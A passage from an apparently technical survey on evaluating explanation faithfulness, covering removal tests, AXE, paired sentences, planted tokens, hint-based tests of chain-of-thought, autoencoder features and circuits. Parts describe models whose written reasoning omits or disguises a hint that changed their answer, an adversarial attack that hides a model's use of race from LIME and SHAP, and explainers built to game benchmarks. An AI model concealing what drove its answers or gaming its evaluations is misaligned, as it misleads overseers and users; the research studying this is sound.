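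Another approach leaves the model unchanged and makes the altered text more natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model, an editor, to replace the important tokens with plausible alternatives. The paper compares this with deleting tokens, hiding them from the model's attention, and substituting a placeholder for an unknown or masked word. The editor consistently produced text that resembled the model's usual inputs. The ranking of explainers was consistent when the editor chose the replacements, but it differed significantly under the other methods.

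This is good evidence that how a word is removed affects which explainer ranks highest. It doesn't establish that the editor's ranking is correct, because a natural replacement adds its own meaning, as "all" does when it replaces "not".

The replacement value can also favour some tokens directly. If the evaluator substitutes a padding token, which normally fills empty space, replacing a word that the model represents much like padding will hardly change the model's output. Amara and colleagues note that this favours explainers that highlight words far from the replacement value. The logistic regression example had the same problem with a feature that was already at its average.

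### Explainers that optimise the test

Zhou and Shah call a measure solvable if one can search directly for the explanation that scores best on it. Their search maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It tries every word in first place and keeps the 100 most promising choices, or all of them if there are fewer. It then tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence. This works because the formula adds one term per step, so an unfinished ranking has a partial score.

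They tested the search on a sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences that averaged 19 words. The last column below shows what share of the inserted words an explainer ranked at the top in a separate experiment, in which they trained classifiers on texts with random labels and inserted a sentence into each text that revealed its label.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Inserted words found |
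|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 0.70 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0.25 |

The search scores best on the measure it optimizes, as expected. Zhou and Shah recommend it as an explainer because it also took slightly less time than LIME. They found few signs that it exploits quirks in that measure's formula. It stayed competitive on three of four other measures. On the fourth, random scores ranked first, which they attribute to a flaw in that measure.

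The last column is a reason for caution, because nobody could have predicted it from the others. The search came first or joint first in three of six versions of the experiment with known words, but LIME or SHAP beat it in the other three. The plain gradient did poorly on the removal tests, yet it found slightly more of the inserted words than the search did. The two sets of results came from different classifiers, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

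A high score on a removal test shows that an explainer's definition of importance is close to the one built into the test. For example, if a test correlates an explainer's scores with the drops in the model's output when single features are deleted, occlusion gets the best possible result because its scores are those drops. Zhou and Shah observe that one can also turn any explainer into a measure on which it ranks first.

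An explainer can't pass a test with planted words in this way, because the evaluator has information that the explainer lacks. A test based on a few verified decisive tokens has the same advantage, as long as the explainer's designer can't guess them. For example, if every labeled token is a negation, an explainer that always highlights negations would score very well.

Some tests described as needing no ground truth still compare explanations with a reference. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) score image explainers partly by how far their attributions are from Shapley values, which they treat as the true contributions. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute, so they estimate them by sampling and compare averages over the highest- or lowest-scoring pixels to reduce the error. Shapley values are a defensible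 definition of contribution, but someone who prefers another definition has no reason to accept the results.

### Comparing paired sentences

Another test, which Amara and colleagues call coherency, compares the explanations of a model's predictions for two sentences that differ in one word. The evaluator first decides whether the edit should change the prediction. Replacing "park" with "basement" in "My sister went to the park and saw a" probably should, while replacing it with a close synonym probably shouldn't. The evaluator then runs the model on both sentences, explains both predictions, and compares the change in the explanations with the change in the predictions, since similar predictions should have similar explanations.

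Each step requires a judgement about how similar two words must be to count as synonyms, how large a change in the prediction is significant, or how similar two explanations should be. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend edits with indisputable effects, such as changing a subject from singular to plural, which changes the form of the verb.

An edit can also change the prediction, and therefore what the explanation has to explain. If it changes the number or position of the tokens, it may alter the scores even when the prediction stays the same. Replacing one token with another keeps the number and positions fixed but can still change the prediction. Suppose we change "not" to "all" in the dinner sentence and the most likely next word changes from "hungry" to "full". "Dinner" may now get a much higher score because a meal is a better reason to be full than to be hungry. Explaining "hungry"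 in both sentences would keep the target the same, but "dinner" might still affect the prediction differently beside "not" than beside "all".

A changed score for an unlabelled token is therefore not in itself an error. The comparison can reveal instability, such as a jump in the score of "After" when the model's probabilities have barely moved, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is wrong.

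### AXE: recovering the output from the top features

Rawal and colleagues reject both fixed references and removal tests. Their paper concerns single predictions from tables of data, and it proposes three principles:

- **Local contextualization:** when the data point changes, a measure should not always prefer the same explanation.
- **Model relativism:** when the model changes, a measure should not always prefer the same explanation.
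- **On-manifold evaluation:** a score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. (The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.)

They argue that fixed references violate the first two. For a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3, benchmarks often use those weights as the reference for every row, a practice Akhavan Rahnama also criticises. Measures based on order and sign give full marks to any two positive scores in the right order. They would do the same if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although these are very different models.

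The first complaint is convincing. The second has more to do with rank-based measures than with references, since cosine similarity would distinguish these models. A reference can also satisfy both principles if it is measured on the model and input being explained. For example, a decisive token does so if it has passed the replacement check on that model and sentence.

Removal tests violate the third principle because they depend on the model's response to artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues examine two of them. PGI adds noise to the most important features and measures how much the output changes, and PGU does the same with the least important ones. The paper shows that this family of tests inherently favors certain explanation methods. If the test measures how well the scores predict the model's outputs at random points around the input, with squared errors and Gaussian noise, LIME's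 explanation is the best possible one. As the noise shrinks, the best explanation becomes the gradient, and with another way of sampling points it becomes SHAP's.

Their alternative is called AXE, short for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation. For each row of the dataset, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest absolute scores in that row's explanation.
2. Ignore all other columns.
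3. Find the k rows that are closest to this one on the remaining columns.
4. Predict the model's output for this row from its outputs for those k neighbours.
5. Count a success if the prediction matches the model's actual output.

The AXE score is the share of successes. To avoid choosing n, one can repeat the procedure for every n and take the area under the resulting curve. The published procedure has no step that leaves the row itself out of the search for neighbours. An implementation should exclude it, because with k = 1 a row could otherwise be its own neighbour, and a bad explanation could get a perfect score.

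Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of 5,000 points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and ignores the second. Take the point (2, 2). If an explanation ranks the first feature higher, the point's neighbours come from the two right-hand clusters, where every output is 1, so AXE recovers the model's output. If it ranks the second feature higher, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where half the outputs are 0, and the explanation scores about 0.5. PGI gives both explanations 0 unless the noise is wide enough to move the point across the boundary, and noise that wide tends to produce points unlike the data.

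For a real diabetes prediction, with n = 4 and k = 5, AXE gives SHAP a score of 1.0, Integrated Gradients (a gradient method) 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. These scores appear to be the share of the five neighbours with the right output. If so, SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour, which is too little to choose between them for one patient.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

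The main experiment uses an attack by Slack and colleagues that produces models that base decisions about real people entirely on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, but respond to an irrelevant "foil" feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate. LIME and SHAP then attribute the decisions to the foil, so the model appears fair.

Rawal and colleagues built ten such cases from three datasets on credit and criminal justice. They wrote explanations by hand, each naming the protected attribute, a foil or some other feature as the most important, and checked whether each measure ranked the explanations naming the protected attribute above those naming a foil. AXE did so in all ten cases, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven. But in two of PGI's seven successes, explanations naming some other unused feature outscored the correct one, and in a third they tied with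 it.

This is a strong result against tests that rely on artificial inputs, but it is also the easiest situation for AXE, because the protected attribute completely determines the output and so must be the most predictive feature. Correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, while explanations naming features that the model didn't use still scored between 0.53 and 0.79. Those lower scores could come from an imbalance between the two outputs or from a correlation between the unused features and the protected attribute. An AXE score of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an unused feature would score on the same data.

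In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the principles to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. They argue that explanations should bring out the differences within a set so that people can choose, say, the model that doesn't use race. Their evidence is the same ten cases.

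I don't think AXE can distinguish between two models in the hardest cases, where both give the same output for every row. It uses only the dataset, the explanations and the model's outputs on the dataset, so any explanation gets the same AXE score for both models, even if one uses race and the other uses postcode. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE can distinguish models in the set that make different predictions.

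### Is a predictive feature a used feature?

The postcode example shows that a feature can predict the output without the model using it, but a model can also use features that don't predict the output individually. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common, knowing just one feature doesn't help predict the output. With n = 1, AXE would score an explanation naming either feature at about 0.5, although the model uses both.

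An explanation can also reveal the output through which features it selects. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) studies explainers that train one network to select features and a second to predict the output from the selection. If the first network selects "After" for one class and "they" for the other, the second can predict the class just from which word was selected. The paper proves that, for classification without noise, such a code needs at most one selected feature per input. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that, on film reviews, measures called EVAL-X failed to detect explanations built to encode the prediction.

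AXE doesn't train on the selections, so this code wouldn't work directly, but a related trick could. Suppose the model's two outputs are equally common and a table has five features that the model doesn't use. Each of these features recovers the right output for about half the rows. If these successes are independent, at least one feature succeeds for 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of rows. An explainer that searched for that feature row by row would score about as well as the correct explanations above, even though it named only features the model didn't use. Rawal and colleagues didn't test such an explainer, so a high AXE score is more convincing when the explainer wasn't designed with AXE in mind.

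*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns an explanation into a predictor and tests it on data that the explanation hasn't seen. The result measures how much predictive information the explanation contains, which is what a user needs to anticipate a model's decisions. The paper claims to measure only this, not whether the explanation identifies the features the model used.

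AXE is also hard to apply to generated text, because it needs many rows with the same columns, and sentences don't have columns. One could look for other texts that contain "dinner" and "not" and check whether the model continues them with "hungry", but few would be similar enough, and word order would affect the result.

### Removal tests against known locations

How well does a removal test agree with ground truth when both are available? Baer and colleagues could check this on their artificial time series because they knew where they had added each pattern. They compared the explainers' success at finding it with a removal test called the degradation score. This test replaces time points in two orders, most important first and least important first, with either zeros or random noise:

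degradation score = average over steps of [p(least important first) − p(most important first)]

Here p is the model's probability for the class after each replacement. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means replacing the supposedly important points lowered p more.

The known locations, as described earlier, favoured the class with the longer or stronger pattern (class 1) in seven of the eight datasets. The removal test favoured the other class, class 0, in six. Across datasets and classes, the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. In one dataset with waves of different strengths, Integrated Gradients had a degradation score of 0.778 for class 0 but a normalised area of only 0.170 against the known locations. For class 1, occlusion had 0.231 and 0.681. (All four figures are for a network called ResNet, with zeros as the replacement.)

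The detailed results suggest that much of the conflict comes from ResNet, one of the two networks in the study. Six datasets contain pulses, waves or trends. When scores are averaged over explainers and replacement values, explanations for class 1 match the known locations better than those for class 0 in all six datasets, for both networks. On the removal test, explanations for class 0 score higher in all six for ResNet, but in only two for the other network, InceptionTime. One possible reason, which Baer and colleagues didn't test, is that ResNet outputs class 1 by default when a series looks disturbed. Replacing the pattern would then lower the probability of class 0 but hardly affect class 1, however good the explanation was.

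The known locations are also an imperfect reference. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only part of a pattern, such as the point where a level changes, so this is another case of the blame problem. The study shows that the two kinds of measure can't replace each other, but it doesn't show which one is right when they disagree.

### Using the tests alongside known tokens

When only part of the ground truth is known, removal tests are most useful on a token that the explanations disagree about, such as "dinner". If replacing "dinner" with several natural alternatives, such as "practice" in "After practice they are not", sharply lowers the probability of "hungry", the score of zero for "dinner" is hard to defend.

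A small change would be much weaker evidence, as with the replacement check. So the tests can identify more tokens that matter, but they rarely identify tokens that don't.

Before relying on a removal test for unlabelled tokens, the evaluator can check whether it ranks the explainers in the same order as a test on the verified tokens. A match is only mildly reassuring, since obvious tokens may be easier for both tests. If the rankings differ, as with ResNet, the evaluator has reason to examine how the model reacts to altered inputs before trusting either one.

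Retraining and AXE are less suitable for this purpose. Retraining measures whether the data contain the same information elsewhere, and AXE measures whether the named features predict the model's outputs on real data. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's decisions can be predicted from race may need such a measure, even if the model never used race. But finding out whether "dinner" contributed to "hungry" requires intervening on the model that wrote "hungry".

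## Partial ground truth for written explanations and for model internals

The explanations discussed so far are lists of scores for the parts of an input. A language model can also explain its answer in words, and a researcher can explain it by pointing to features inside the model. Evaluators usually know only a few of the things that a correct explanation of either kind should contain.

### Hints in written reasoning

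Many recent language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers may take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is one, researchers add a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to the one the hint suggests, they know the hint was one influence on the answer and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

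Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed this answer to a Stanford professor, another placed it in a fake answer key, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. The score is

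acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young took the design from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The hint plays the same role as a decisive token that has passed the replacement check. Because the hint is the only labelled item, the acknowledgement rate is a form of recall. Everything else in the question and the reasoning is unlabelled, so a model that mentions the hint and adds three invented reasons still gets a perfect score.

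The label can be wrong because a model may switch to the suggested answer for a reason unrelated to the hint. With four options, a random switch has a one in three chance of landing on that answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes Chen and colleagues' correction, which divides the observed rate by a factor that accounts for chance switches. If the factor is 0.9, for example, an observed rate of 27% becomes 30%. *CRoS* (2026) tries to make chance matches rare by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by having the model produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. This makes the label more reliable, but it excludes questions that the model finds hard, where a hint may have the most influence.

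### What counts as mentioning the hint

Researchers still have to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers. Searching for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Also passing anything the patterns missed to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, gave a rate of 69.7%.

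| Source of the hint | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automated grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |

On the professor hint, the two methods disagreed in 885 of 2,034 cases. In 883 of these, the combined method accepted the reasoning and Claude rejected it. In a typical example from Young, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The combined method accepts this reasoning because its patterns match the mention of the professor. Claude rejects it because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

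Young describes this as a difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. The panel and Claude received the same instruction, to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, so the gap probably comes mostly from the patterns. They accept any mention before a judge sees it, and they supply at least 90% of the combined method's positive verdicts. (The published rates for the patterns alone are inconsistent. The figures by hint type imply about 82% overall, not 74.4%.)

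Young considers both readings defensible, but they suit different purposes. If the hint changed the answer, then reasoning that treats the professor's view as a coincidence gives a false account of the cause and should be rejected, as it is under the stricter rule. The mention is still useful to someone monitoring models for outside influence, because it shows where to look. The choice also affects which model seems best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the combined method and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

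The evaluator must also choose which text to search, because some models produce a long reasoning trace and then a separate answer for the user. Young searched both for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0%, so a user who sees only the answer would not learn about the hint.

Researchers justify their detectors in different ways. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, used text patterns and spot-checked them manually. The patterns agreed perfectly with human judgement in those checks. These checks show that the patterns find references to the hint, but not that every reference should count.

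Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, preferred a language model as judge, because reasoning can mention a hint without using it. Their judge agreed with their own annotations in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same cases, about 16% of them contained a mention, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed 84% of the time.

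### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Luo and colleagues call an explanation complete if nothing it leaves out affected the answer, and sound if everything it cites as an influence did affect the answer. By these definitions, the hint test checks completeness for a single item and doesn't check soundness.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an incomplete explanation need not be unfaithful, since any readable text has to compress what happens inside a model. In their main experiments with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then gave the rejected explanations two other tests. The first replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. More than 20% of the rejected explanations passed it in many settings, and 60% did in one. The second adjusts the model's parameters so that it unlearns one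 reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that could take this second test passed.

Both tests measure whether the reasoning influenced the answer, whereas the hint test measures whether it names a particular cause. A further experiment by Zaman and Srivastava shows that reasoning can influence the answer without naming the cause. They gave each model the question without the professor hint, together with reasoning that the model had written when the hint was present but that never mentioned it. The hinted answer became more likely, so the reasoning had carried the hint's influence without revealing its source. This is good evidence that such reasoning is more than a justification added afterwards, but it would still mislead a person who reads it to find out why the model chose its answer.

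Their other argument is weaker. They let each model write many explanations for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k mentions the hint. For the professor hint and k = 16, this was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it and below 0.5 for the other two small models. They interpret the rise with k as a sign that a single explanation is merely incomplete. However, any small chance of a mention would produce a rise. If each explanation independently mentions the hint with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

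1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

yet a user who reads one explanation would still miss the hint 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that the curves stay nearly flat for two other hints, but this is what one would see if mentions of those hints were very rare.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how a method can guarantee a perfect completeness score when completeness is scored on one item. In their method, the model answers a question with an explanation, a second model deletes every part of the question that the explanation doesn't credit, and the first model answers again. This removes any unmentioned hint before the final answer. Any hint that still has an influence must have been mentioned, so the acknowledgement rate is 1 by construction. For comparison, they told the model to ignore any opinion the user had expressed.

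They also used a measure that covers every part of the input, here the hint and the question itself. They changed each part and recorded how much the model's answers shifted, then correlated these effects with how often the explanations credited each part.

| Measure | Model | Untreated | Told to ignore opinions | Uncredited parts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement rate | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1 |
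| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.120 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Correlation of credit with effect | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |

The instruction to ignore opinions lowers the acknowledgement rate but appears to improve the correlation. One likely reason is that the acknowledgement rate counts only answers that the hint changed, so it doesn't measure whether the instruction stops a hint from working. The correlation, however, improves when a hint that the explanations don't mention loses its effect. The improvement in the correlation is less certain than the decline in the acknowledgement rate because the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations overlap (0.04 to 0.51 and 0.23 to 0.69 for Qwen).

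### One reference text for many good explanations

Some datasets supply a whole reference explanation instead of a single known influence. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations of answers to science exam questions. The explanations combine short facts from a collection of about 9,000 to show why an answer is correct, so the reference describes the subject matter and not the model.

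One question is what will probably happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that trees are plants, roots are part of plants, and plant roots inhibit erosion. One model's explanation was instead that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that clearing a forest means cutting down trees. This explanation is good but shares no fact with the reference, so it counted as neither relevant nor complete in the automatic evaluation.

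The labels in the reference are reliable but incomplete. Experienced science teachers rated 98.5% of the reference facts as relevant, but they also found about 18 relevant facts per question that were missing from the reference, which contains six on average.

Jansen and colleagues scored explanations for relevance, the share of their facts that the teachers had rated as relevant, and for completeness. The automatic test of completeness passes an explanation if it includes every reference fact that the teachers considered important. The manual test passes it if a person finds no significant gap between question and answer. On 50 questions, with explanations averaging about eight facts, three models scored as follows:

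| Model | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates the facts as text | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Ranks facts and takes the top eight | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Fills in templates with facts | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The automatic test underestimated completeness by 23 to 36 percentage points. It also made the template model look twice as complete as the text generator, although people rated them equally. The template model went from first to last on relevance. The teachers had rated only a shortlist of facts for each question, and the automatic score gave no credit for facts outside it, which is the same error as entering zeros for unlabelled tokens.

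One of the paper's authors judged the explanations' completeness by hand, which could have introduced bias because the team had also built the models. A teacher who judged the same explanations agreed in 89% of cases, so bias is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Rating more facts would in principle fix the relevance score, but it would be expensive. It would not fix the measurement of completeness, because completeness is a property of the whole set of facts. Two explanations can each be complete without sharing a single fact. Even with a correct rating for every fact, someone would still have to check whether the chosen facts connect the question to the answer.

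A larger set of labels can also favour a model trained on it. When Jansen and colleagues scored how well models rank facts, RoBERTa beat a ranking model called TFR-BERT by 0.57 to 0.49 in mean average precision against the original references. Against the teachers' ratings of important facts, TFR-BERT led by 0.63 to 0.61. TFR-BERT had trained on the teachers' ratings and RoBERTa on the original references, so each model outscored the other on the kind of label it was trained on.

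### Scoring truth and coverage separately

When only some facts are available for checking, an evaluator can check whether the explanation's claims about them are true and how many of them it covers. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations of product defects in photographs. The ground truth consists of whether there is a defect, its type and its location. A small language model extracts the explanation's claims on these points, and a formula compares them with the ground truth.

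Wang and colleagues call the two scores faithfulness and completeness. Since both concern the photograph and not the model's workings, "truth" and "coverage" are clearer names here. Let w be the number of wrong claims about type and location, and c the number of correct ones. If the explanation is right that a defect exists, then with the paper's weights

truth = 1 if w = 0, 0.5 if w = 1, 0.25 if w = 2

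coverage = 0.5 + 0.25c

If it is wrong about whether a defect exists, both scores are 0. For a defective product whose type and location can both be checked, this gives:

| What the explanation claims | Truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| There is a defect (no details) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Right type, no location | 1 | 0.75 |
| Right type, wrong location | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Right type, right location | 1 | 1 |
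| Wrong type, wrong location | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| There is no defect | 0 | 0 |

A single score would have to weigh an explanation that gives no details against one that gets the defect's type right and its location wrong. Two separate scores show that the first is safer and the second covers more. Wang and colleagues argue for using both because truth alone doesn't penalise trivial answers. Two experts who rated explanations on both criteria also treated them as different. Among defective products whose explanations correctly reported a defect, the rank correlation between an expert's two ratings was about 0.67.

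The weights, which deduct 0.5 for a first error and 0.25 for a second, are a separate choice that a photograph doesn't determine, but Wang and colleagues report that their results are stable under other weights.

Claims outside the ground truth affect neither score. For example, a model called AnomalyGPT often states the number of defects, which the formula ignores. AnomalyGPT ranked first on truth, largely because its template-like explanations contain few wrong claims of the kind the formula checks. Ignoring unlabelled claims is better than counting them all as false, but it gives models an incentive to be specific only where their claims can't be checked. An evaluator could discourage this by also reporting how many claims went unchecked.

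The scores agreed well with the experts' ratings, with rank correlations of about 0.94 for truth and 0.83 to 0.89 for coverage. But for coverage, the experts had received the same ground truth in words. The agreement therefore supports the formula as a summary of the known facts, but provides much less evidence about claims that go beyond them.

### Features inside a model

Researchers also explain models by their internal workings. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which expresses the model's internal state at a token as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as praise. An explainer can score these features the way it scores words, but nobody has a list of the features that actually mattered.

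In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) created partial ground truth by editing sentences. They either deleted the only sentiment word from a film review sentence or added a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to a neutral sentence. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features.

Before scoring any explainer, they checked whether their measure of the model's output could detect the edits. They compared how strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word before and after each edit. The preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions, against 50% by chance. Without this check, a poor result could have meant either that the explainer had failed or that the test was too insensitive to detect its success.

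They then labelled the features whose activity had changed as positives and a random selection of other features as negatives. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which they chose partly because chance has a known value, 0.5:

| Method | Sentiment added | Sentiment word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
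| Weights of a simple sentiment classifier | 0.610 | 0.503 |

SHAP would have seemed to work fairly well if tested only on additions, and hardly at all if tested only on deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too weak to detect. Alternatively, the features for the deleted word may be inactive in the sentence that remains.

SHAP measures contributions relative to a set of background examples, and the choice of background and negatives could have predetermined the result. If the researchers had used the unedited sentence as the background, the scores would have been proportional to the change in activity, and SHAP would have identified the changed features almost automatically. If they had picked the negatives from the features with the highest average SHAP scores, SHAP would have performed badly. They avoided both problems by using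 ordinary training sentences as the background and choosing the negatives at random.

The positive labels also have a weakness, because a feature's activity can change in response to the edit without the model using that feature afterwards. To test this, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off one at a time and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference. The rank correlation between these effects and the SHAP scores for individual sentences was 0.536 after additions and 0.254 after deletions. This comparison has the same difficulties as removal tests.

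### Circuits as references

A circuit is a set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested programs that search for circuits automatically. They compared the results with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand, counting connections in the researchers' circuit as positives and all others as negatives. A program would therefore lose points for finding a real connection that the researchers had missed.

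The main alternative, which needs no hand-made circuit, is to disable everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that the result is highly sensitive to how one disables a component, for example whether one replaces its activity with its average or with its activity on a different input. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, relies mainly on disabling everything outside the proposed circuit, but it also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. This known circuit has the same strength and drawback as cues planted in training data.

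## Why an unjustified choice of measure is a risk

The cases in the earlier sections suggest an argument for Amara and colleagues' demand that researchers justify their choice of accuracy measure:

1. Several measures are admissible, meaning that a competent researcher could defend using any of them.
2. These measures can rank the same explainers differently.
3. Partial ground truth doesn't show which ranking is right.
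4. The choice of measure can therefore decide which explainer wins.
5. A reader who wants to rely on the result therefore needs to know the reason for the choice.

### How well the argument holds up

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Fewer measures are available for accuracy, because many of the groups concern other qualities, such as how short or how stable an explanation is. Some accuracy measures are also unsuitable for a given comparison, such as a dot product that compares signed scores with unsigned ones. But two suitable measures are enough for the argument. For a sentence with one decisive token, the token's rank and its share of the total importance are both defensible, and neither can replace the other.

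Measures can disagree, but how often they do is harder to establish. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three tests can put the same two explanations of a prediction in opposite orders. The tests are comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which checks how well the scores predict changes in the model's output. Their proof needs only one such case for each pair of tests, so it doesn't show how common reversals are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the explainer ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. Measures can also agree. On tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues got the same order of six explainers from both similarity and divergence. A researcher who has tried only one measure doesn't know whether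 another would give the same order.

Partial ground truth rules out some measures. For example, bpref is useless if no token is known to be unimportant, because it then gives every explanation a perfect score. But if we know that the word "not" mattered, we still can't tell whether to grade an explanation by the word's rank or by its share. Complete ground truth wouldn't be enough to decide this either. The reference that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used for silhouettes covered every body part, and LIME still came last on one measure and first on two others.

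When the ground truth is complete, an explanation that matches it exactly gets the best possible score on any sensible measure, so the measures disagree only about how serious different errors are. With partial ground truth, even a flawless explanation can score lower than another, as happened when F1 penalised an explainer for naming three important tokens that had no labels.

More data would make the average rank and average share more precise, but it wouldn't make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness differ mainly because they test different claims, and less because of measurement error. A list of scores could mean that its top word mattered most, that its top few words are enough to produce the prediction, or that its scores predict what happens when someone changes a word. The list doesn't show which of these is meant, so the evaluator has to decide from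 the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues analyze tests that alter the input, but the same reasoning applies to rank and share.

The choice of measure can therefore decide the result. Readers need to know the reason for it because few of them have the scores or the time to apply a different measure themselves. A stated reason lets them judge whether the measure suits their purpose. For example, "users of this tool see only the top word" is a good reason to grade by rank, and a reader whose users see a full heatmap will know that the result may not apply to them. The reason also has to make sense without any mention of which explainer scored best, because almost anyone can find an argument for a measure after seeing a result they like.

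### Eighteen versions of one test

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) showed how much a researcher can change a result while following common practice. It used a removal test for image classifiers, which replaces more and more pixels and records the model's output. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better.

To run this test, a researcher has to choose how many pixels to replace at each step, what to replace them with, and whether to normalise the importance scores first. Wickstrøm and colleagues took three step sizes and three replacements (two kinds of random noise, and blurring) from the literature, and tested each pairing with and without normalisation, which makes 18 combinations.

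They compared three explainers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's output backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Saliency is a gradient method, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP. The images came from four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and photographs (ImageNet).

The starting point was a typical combination from the literature, with uniform noise as the replacement and no normalisation. For each explainer in turn, they then searched the 18 combinations for the one that gave it the largest advantage over the other two. These are the results for the X-rays, together with a simpler comparison on the digits that changes only the replacement:

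| Dataset and settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform noise | 25.19 | **20.23** | 23.94 |
| MNIST, blurring | **19.31** | 22.96 | 24.87 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, typical settings | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
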